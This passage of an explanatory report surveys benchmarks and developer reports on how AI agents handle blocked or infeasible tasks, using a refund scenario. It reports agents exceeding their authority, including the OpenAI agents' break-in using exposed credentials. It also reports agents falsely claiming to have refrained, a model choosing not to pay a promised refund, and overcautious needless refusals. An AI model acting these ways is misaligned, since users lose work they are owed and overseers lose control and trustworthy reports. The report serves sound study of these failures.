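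Across nine models, a judge found blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of all runs and in 87.4% of runs with contradictory or impossible goals. These rates include undesirable intentions that the agent did not carry out. Agents fully carried out such intentions in 41.3% of all runs and in 28.9% of runs with contradictory or impossible goals, where nearly half of the tasks could not be completed.

One task asked for a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that this was unsafe and unrealistic, but entered the number because the user had asked for it. When the graphical tool rejected the size, some agents used system commands instead, which sometimes left the machine unable to start. In another task, agents opened an image and selected the crop tool before noticing that the requested size was negative.

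The rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs to reliably provoke the behaviour. The judge model, o4-mini, also slightly overcounted it. When checked against human labels on 48 runs, about one in eleven of its positive verdicts was wrong. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger.

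Instructing the agents to pause and reflect before each step lowered the rate from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Some agents given this instruction described the danger more clearly but still went ahead.

### Tests without a screen

The most detailed evidence comes from agents that call functions or type commands. These agents usually get clearer information than GUI agents about what is available, so their results may well overstate how well GUI agents recognise blocks.

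Cheng and colleagues gave their infeasible tasks to nine models and told each one to judge feasibility first and return a stop signal if it lacked a necessary function. False continuation, the share of infeasible tasks in which the model carried on, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Runs that carried on used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

Larger models were not consistently better. The rate of false continuation, or carrying on with an infeasible task, fell with size in the Qwen3.5 family but rose by 29.3% between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama 3.1. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor helped much more. Qwen3.5-122B carried on in 57.8% of infeasible tasks by itself, but in only 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed. A planner has to list the required functions before any are called, which makes a missing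 one easier to notice. The false continuation rate doesn't count needless refusals, so an agent that refused every task would score a perfect 0%.

The study also describes models completing some infeasible tasks correctly, perhaps by remembering the answers from training. But for every model and dataset, the number of these completions equals the number of false continuations. This would mean that every run that continued succeeded, so the completions counted as correct probably include ordinary failures.

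#### Recognising a block and acting on it

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 blocked command-line tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks but responded correctly in only 40.6%. To count as correct, it had to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task itself and give the right reason. Part of the gap may therefore come from tasks where the agent described the problem but didn't follow the procedure for abandoning the task.

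The researchers then let a program search for better harnesses by changing the prompts and control flow but not the model. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the score on the tasks used in the search rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a separate customer-service test, a harness found in the same way scored no better on new blocked tasks than before (25%), and its success rate on feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A harness from another search that also rewarded completing feasible tasks avoided that loss but correctly handled only two more of the 32 new blocked tasks.

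One experimental harness detected many blocks itself and wrote the refusal for the agent. Chen and colleagues gave the agent no credit for these refusals because they wanted to measure the agent's own judgement. For the accounts team, a harness that reliably stops the refund would be just as useful as an agent that recognises the block.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is feasible, and the other differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the feasible tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others.

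The kind of obstacle mattered more than when it appeared. Models passed 67% of pairs with insufficient tools but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence. Chen and colleagues found instead that blocks discovered during the work were the hardest, but their command-line search set had only nine such tasks. The two results are compatible if such blocks are hard mainly when the agent has to notice a conflict in something that looks usable. In 74% of the failures on blocks that appeared during a run, the agent had already received the decisive information and continued anyway.

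### What agents do when they are blocked

When the refund needs a manager's approval, the agent can respond in at least six ways:

| Response | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| Stop and name the obstacle | It remains unsubmitted, and the user knows why |
| Ask | The agent asks the user for a decision or a missing fact, then continues |
| Hand over | A manager receives the prepared refund and takes over |
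| Claim success falsely | The user believes that the customer has been paid |
| Substitute another goal | The agent refunds 100.00, or issues a credit note that nobody requested |
| Exceed its authority | The agent approves the refund from the manager's open session |

Any of the first three can be right. The agent can suggest a substitute goal, but the user has to choose it. The harness also limits the agent's options. The prompt that Bang and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld let the agent declare a task infeasible but not ask the user for clarification. If it had found two customers called J. Martin, it would have had to guess which one the user meant or declare the task infeasible.

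Stopping without an explanation is another common response. In the tasks where agents should have refused or asked, Liu and colleagues recorded four outcomes:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and explained itself.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never clearly refused or asked.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead or delivered a result it should have withheld.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have refrained.

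The last outcome is the rarest. It is also the most misleading, because the user has no reason to look for damage. The prospect of lasting damage did not make agents more careful. They held back about as often when a mistake would change stored data as when they only had to write a report.

An agent should check the step most likely to be blocked before it takes one that it can't undo. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Cancelling first could leave the traveller with no flight.

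#### What developers report

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes tests of the model, Anthropic reports an increase in overly agentic behaviour in computer use, with the model taking more initiative than the user wanted. In a small pilot study with graphical applications, it also found misuse that was rarer or absent in text conversations, and concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective on graphical interfaces. The pilot study concerned harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about blocked tasks.

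The card also includes a case of false reporting from a simulated business run by Andon Labs, an outside testing company. The model had promised a customer a $3.50 refund, noticed that it had never sent the money, and decided not to send it. Nothing blocked the payment, so an agent can falsely report a refund even when it could have made one.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, a model exceeded the user's authorisation, or overstated it, to finish a task. Anthropic's figure isn't comparable to the 80.8% from BLIND-ACT, because it covers all kinds of use, while BLIND-ACT contains only tasks designed to provoke mistakes. A completion is also usually a single response, and a long computer task can need hundreds of them.

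OpenAI found related behaviour when it investigated the July 2026 incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Chen and colleagues, one agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident.

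### Stopping or asking too soon

An agent that refuses too readily can be as useless as one that never refuses. When real blocks are rare, most stops are needless. If 50 of 1,000 refunds are blocked, an agent that stops on 90% of these and 10% of the others makes 45 justified stops and 95 needless ones.

Huang and colleagues found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes ending a task from carrying on, and strengthened it to make the model more likely to stop. When they strengthened it only after detecting a conflict, and also used the extra prompt, five models stopped on 58.6% of infeasible instructions instead of 6.9%, while success on feasible ones fell only from 75.8% to 73.2%. Strengthening the pattern on every input cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on feasible instructions from 76.8% to 29.2%.

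Agents with good evidence can avoid needless refusals. The preliminary check by Kumar and colleagues, which inspects the system without changing anything, rejected 20 of 27 infeasible OSWorld tasks and no feasible ones. Asking an agent to reconsider may also help. When Chen and colleagues asked the customer-service agent to review its judgements about feasibility, it corrected 57.9% of the wrong ones and reversed only 2.5% of the right ones.

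Asking has a similar balance. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question targeted one of the missing facts. The table shows the results on the database tasks, where each model had three attempts:

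| Model | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-5.4 asked about too few of the gaps, while Gemini asked many irrelevant questions. The test is strict because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and a sensible question about anything else counted as irrelevant.

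An agent also can't ask all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description but no access to the database, it asked about 11% of the missing facts. It had to begin the work to find out which facts were missing. For the refund, the agent may discover that there are two customers called J. Martin only after it searches for the name. It should look as far as it safely can, then ask one specific question before it commits any changes.

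### What a useful handover contains

A message such as "I couldn't complete the task" leaves the accounts team to repeat the agent's work, and perhaps to repeat a payment. A person taking over needs to know:

- what remains of the task, and what the agent has already changed
- any action whose outcome is unknown, such as a Submit that timed out
- the exact obstacle, with the wording of the message and the place where it appeared
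- what the agent tried, and which likely routes it left untried
- what would remove the obstacle, such as a permission, a missing fact, more time or a different goal
- any deadline, for instance when a draft will expire

For the refund, the agent might write: "The refund of 120.00 on invoice 4417 is not in the ledger. I filled in the form and saved it as a draft. When I submitted it, the system required a manager's approval because the amount is above 100.00. Please approve the draft, or tell me to delete it."

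The agent should take these facts from the harness's log and a fresh look at the ledger, because its own summary may repeat an earlier mistake. A colleague may pay the refund or cancel the invoice while the agent waits for the reply, so once approval arrives, the agent has to check the ledger and the draft again before it submits anything.
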